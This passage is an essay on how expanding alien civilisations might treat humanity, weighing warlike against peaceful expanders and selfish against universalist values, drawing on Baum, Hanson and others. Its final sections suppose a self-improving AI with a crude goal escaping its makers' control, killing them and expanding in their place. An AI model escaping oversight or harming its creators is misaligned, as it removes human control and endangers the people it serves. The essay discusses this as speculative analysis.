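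They would also face similar problems. Every large society has members who enjoy shared benefits without contributing, and people who serve themselves when they are supposed to be working for others. Norms of fairness, honesty and punishment help with both, so we might expect such norms on many planets.

This argument is weak because its evidence comes from a single planet. The later steps, in which rich trading societies and technology companies come out ahead, may only describe recent human history. Small differences between founders could also have large effects if their machines preserve those differences for billions of years. And the norms mainly govern behaviour within a society, so aliens who shared them could still be as hostile to outsiders as the parochial altruists in Choi and Bowles's simulation.

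If founders are alike, the starting odds of 1:1 are misleading, because nearly all civilisations might be warlike or hardly any might be. With starting odds of 1,000:1 and the other assumptions in the first table unchanged, the warlike would still hold 99.9% of the territory after all the filters. Selection would have little variation to act on, and humanity's own behaviour would be one of the best guides to everyone else's.

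### Conduct towards equals and towards the weak

Even if we knew reliably how a civilisation behaves, we would not know what it ultimately values. The pressures discussed so far favour an expander that moves quickly, defends itself and watches its neighbours. An expander that wants as many flourishing lives as possible has good reason to do all three. It could settle every empty system, leave inhabited planets alone and keep enough weapons to protect them, and from a distance its fleets might look just like a conqueror's.

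The opposite combination, peace with equals and conquest of the weak, is also possible. Suppose a civilisation has a 50% chance of winning a war against an equal, and would lose the equivalent of 60% of the disputed territory in the fighting. Attacking is then worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 of the territory, so it keeps the peace. Against a planet that cannot fight back, it is almost certain to win and loses almost nothing, so attacking is worth nearly the full value of the planet. If it cares only about itself, it may live peacefully beside its equals for a billion years and still take over that planet on arrival.

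Baum and colleagues argue that extraterrestrials able to reach us would almost certainly be far more advanced than we are, so the outcome would depend mainly on what they wanted. They would have no fear of losing to restrain them, and we could take very little reassurance from even a long record of peace with their equals. Hanson and colleagues expect a meeting in a billion years or so. By then our descendants might themselves be an expanding civilisation with its own defences, in which case the other civilisation's conduct towards its equals would be a much better guide to how it would treat them.

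Baum and colleagues sort the possible results of contact into beneficial, neutral and harmful. Extraterrestrials might help us avoid disasters, remain invisible, or attack us. They could also do harm without meaning to, for example by bringing a disease or an invasive species, or by losing control of an AI. Baum and colleagues give no probabilities, and they warn that the large number of harmful scenarios does not make harm likely.

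They distinguish selfish civilisations, which give intrinsic value only to their own lives and welfare, from universalist ones, which value the same things wherever they occur. A selfish civilisation might attack us for resources or power. A universalist one would have no bias against us, but it might still destroy us if it could use our resources to create more of what it valued. It might also conclude from the damage we do to other species that we would become a threat to other civilisations, and attack before we could spread. Good intentions are therefore not enough to protect the weak without some limit on what may be done to them.

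Baum and colleagues see reason for hope because, like Sagan and Newman, they think uncooperative civilisations may not last long. If rapid growth eventually ruins the civilisations that depend on it, the survivors may have learned to live on the resources they have and not need Earth's. However, some might expand as fast as they could sustain. Such a "maximally expansive" civilisation would probably use up Earth's resources, and destroy us if we got in the way.

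### AI successors with traits of their own

The odds so far assume that expanding civilisations keep the character of the species that founded them. Olson mentions another possibility, in which a self-improving AI with a crude goal, such as maximising performance, escapes its makers' control and has no reason to stop at the edge of its home system. A reader's comment on *replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* similarly suggests that AIs whose only goal is something like making paperclips would probably become grabby.

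Such accidents weaken the self-destruction filter. Lane observes that a superintelligent AI might kill its creators, but would leave other civilisations in as much danger as before. The AI would carry on the expansion in its creators' place.

In the earlier example, two of 20 warlike civilisations and ten of 20 peaceful ones survive, and the other 28 destroy themselves. Suppose eight of those 28 die because of their own AIs, which then expand in their place. The other assumptions stay the same.

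| Character of the eight AIs | Warlike to peaceful among expanders | Warlike share of territory |
|---|---|---|
| All peaceful | 2:18 | 40% |
| Half warlike | 6:14 | 72% |
| All warlike | 10:10 | 86% |

An AI that has killed its makers is willing to harm those weaker than itself, but it might still prefer a deal to a war with an equal. It need not have evolved a taste for revenge or glory, so it could calculate the losses from fighting without being swayed by either. It would, however, have no reason to spare a species like ours unless that served its goal, and even if its makers had been peaceful, we could infer little from that about how it would treat us.

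Makers who keep control of their AI could pass on more of their character, including any suspicion of strangers. They could do this by training it on their own writings, for example, as developers do on Earth. They could also try to build something kinder than themselves, and their success or failure would matter long after their own species had died out.
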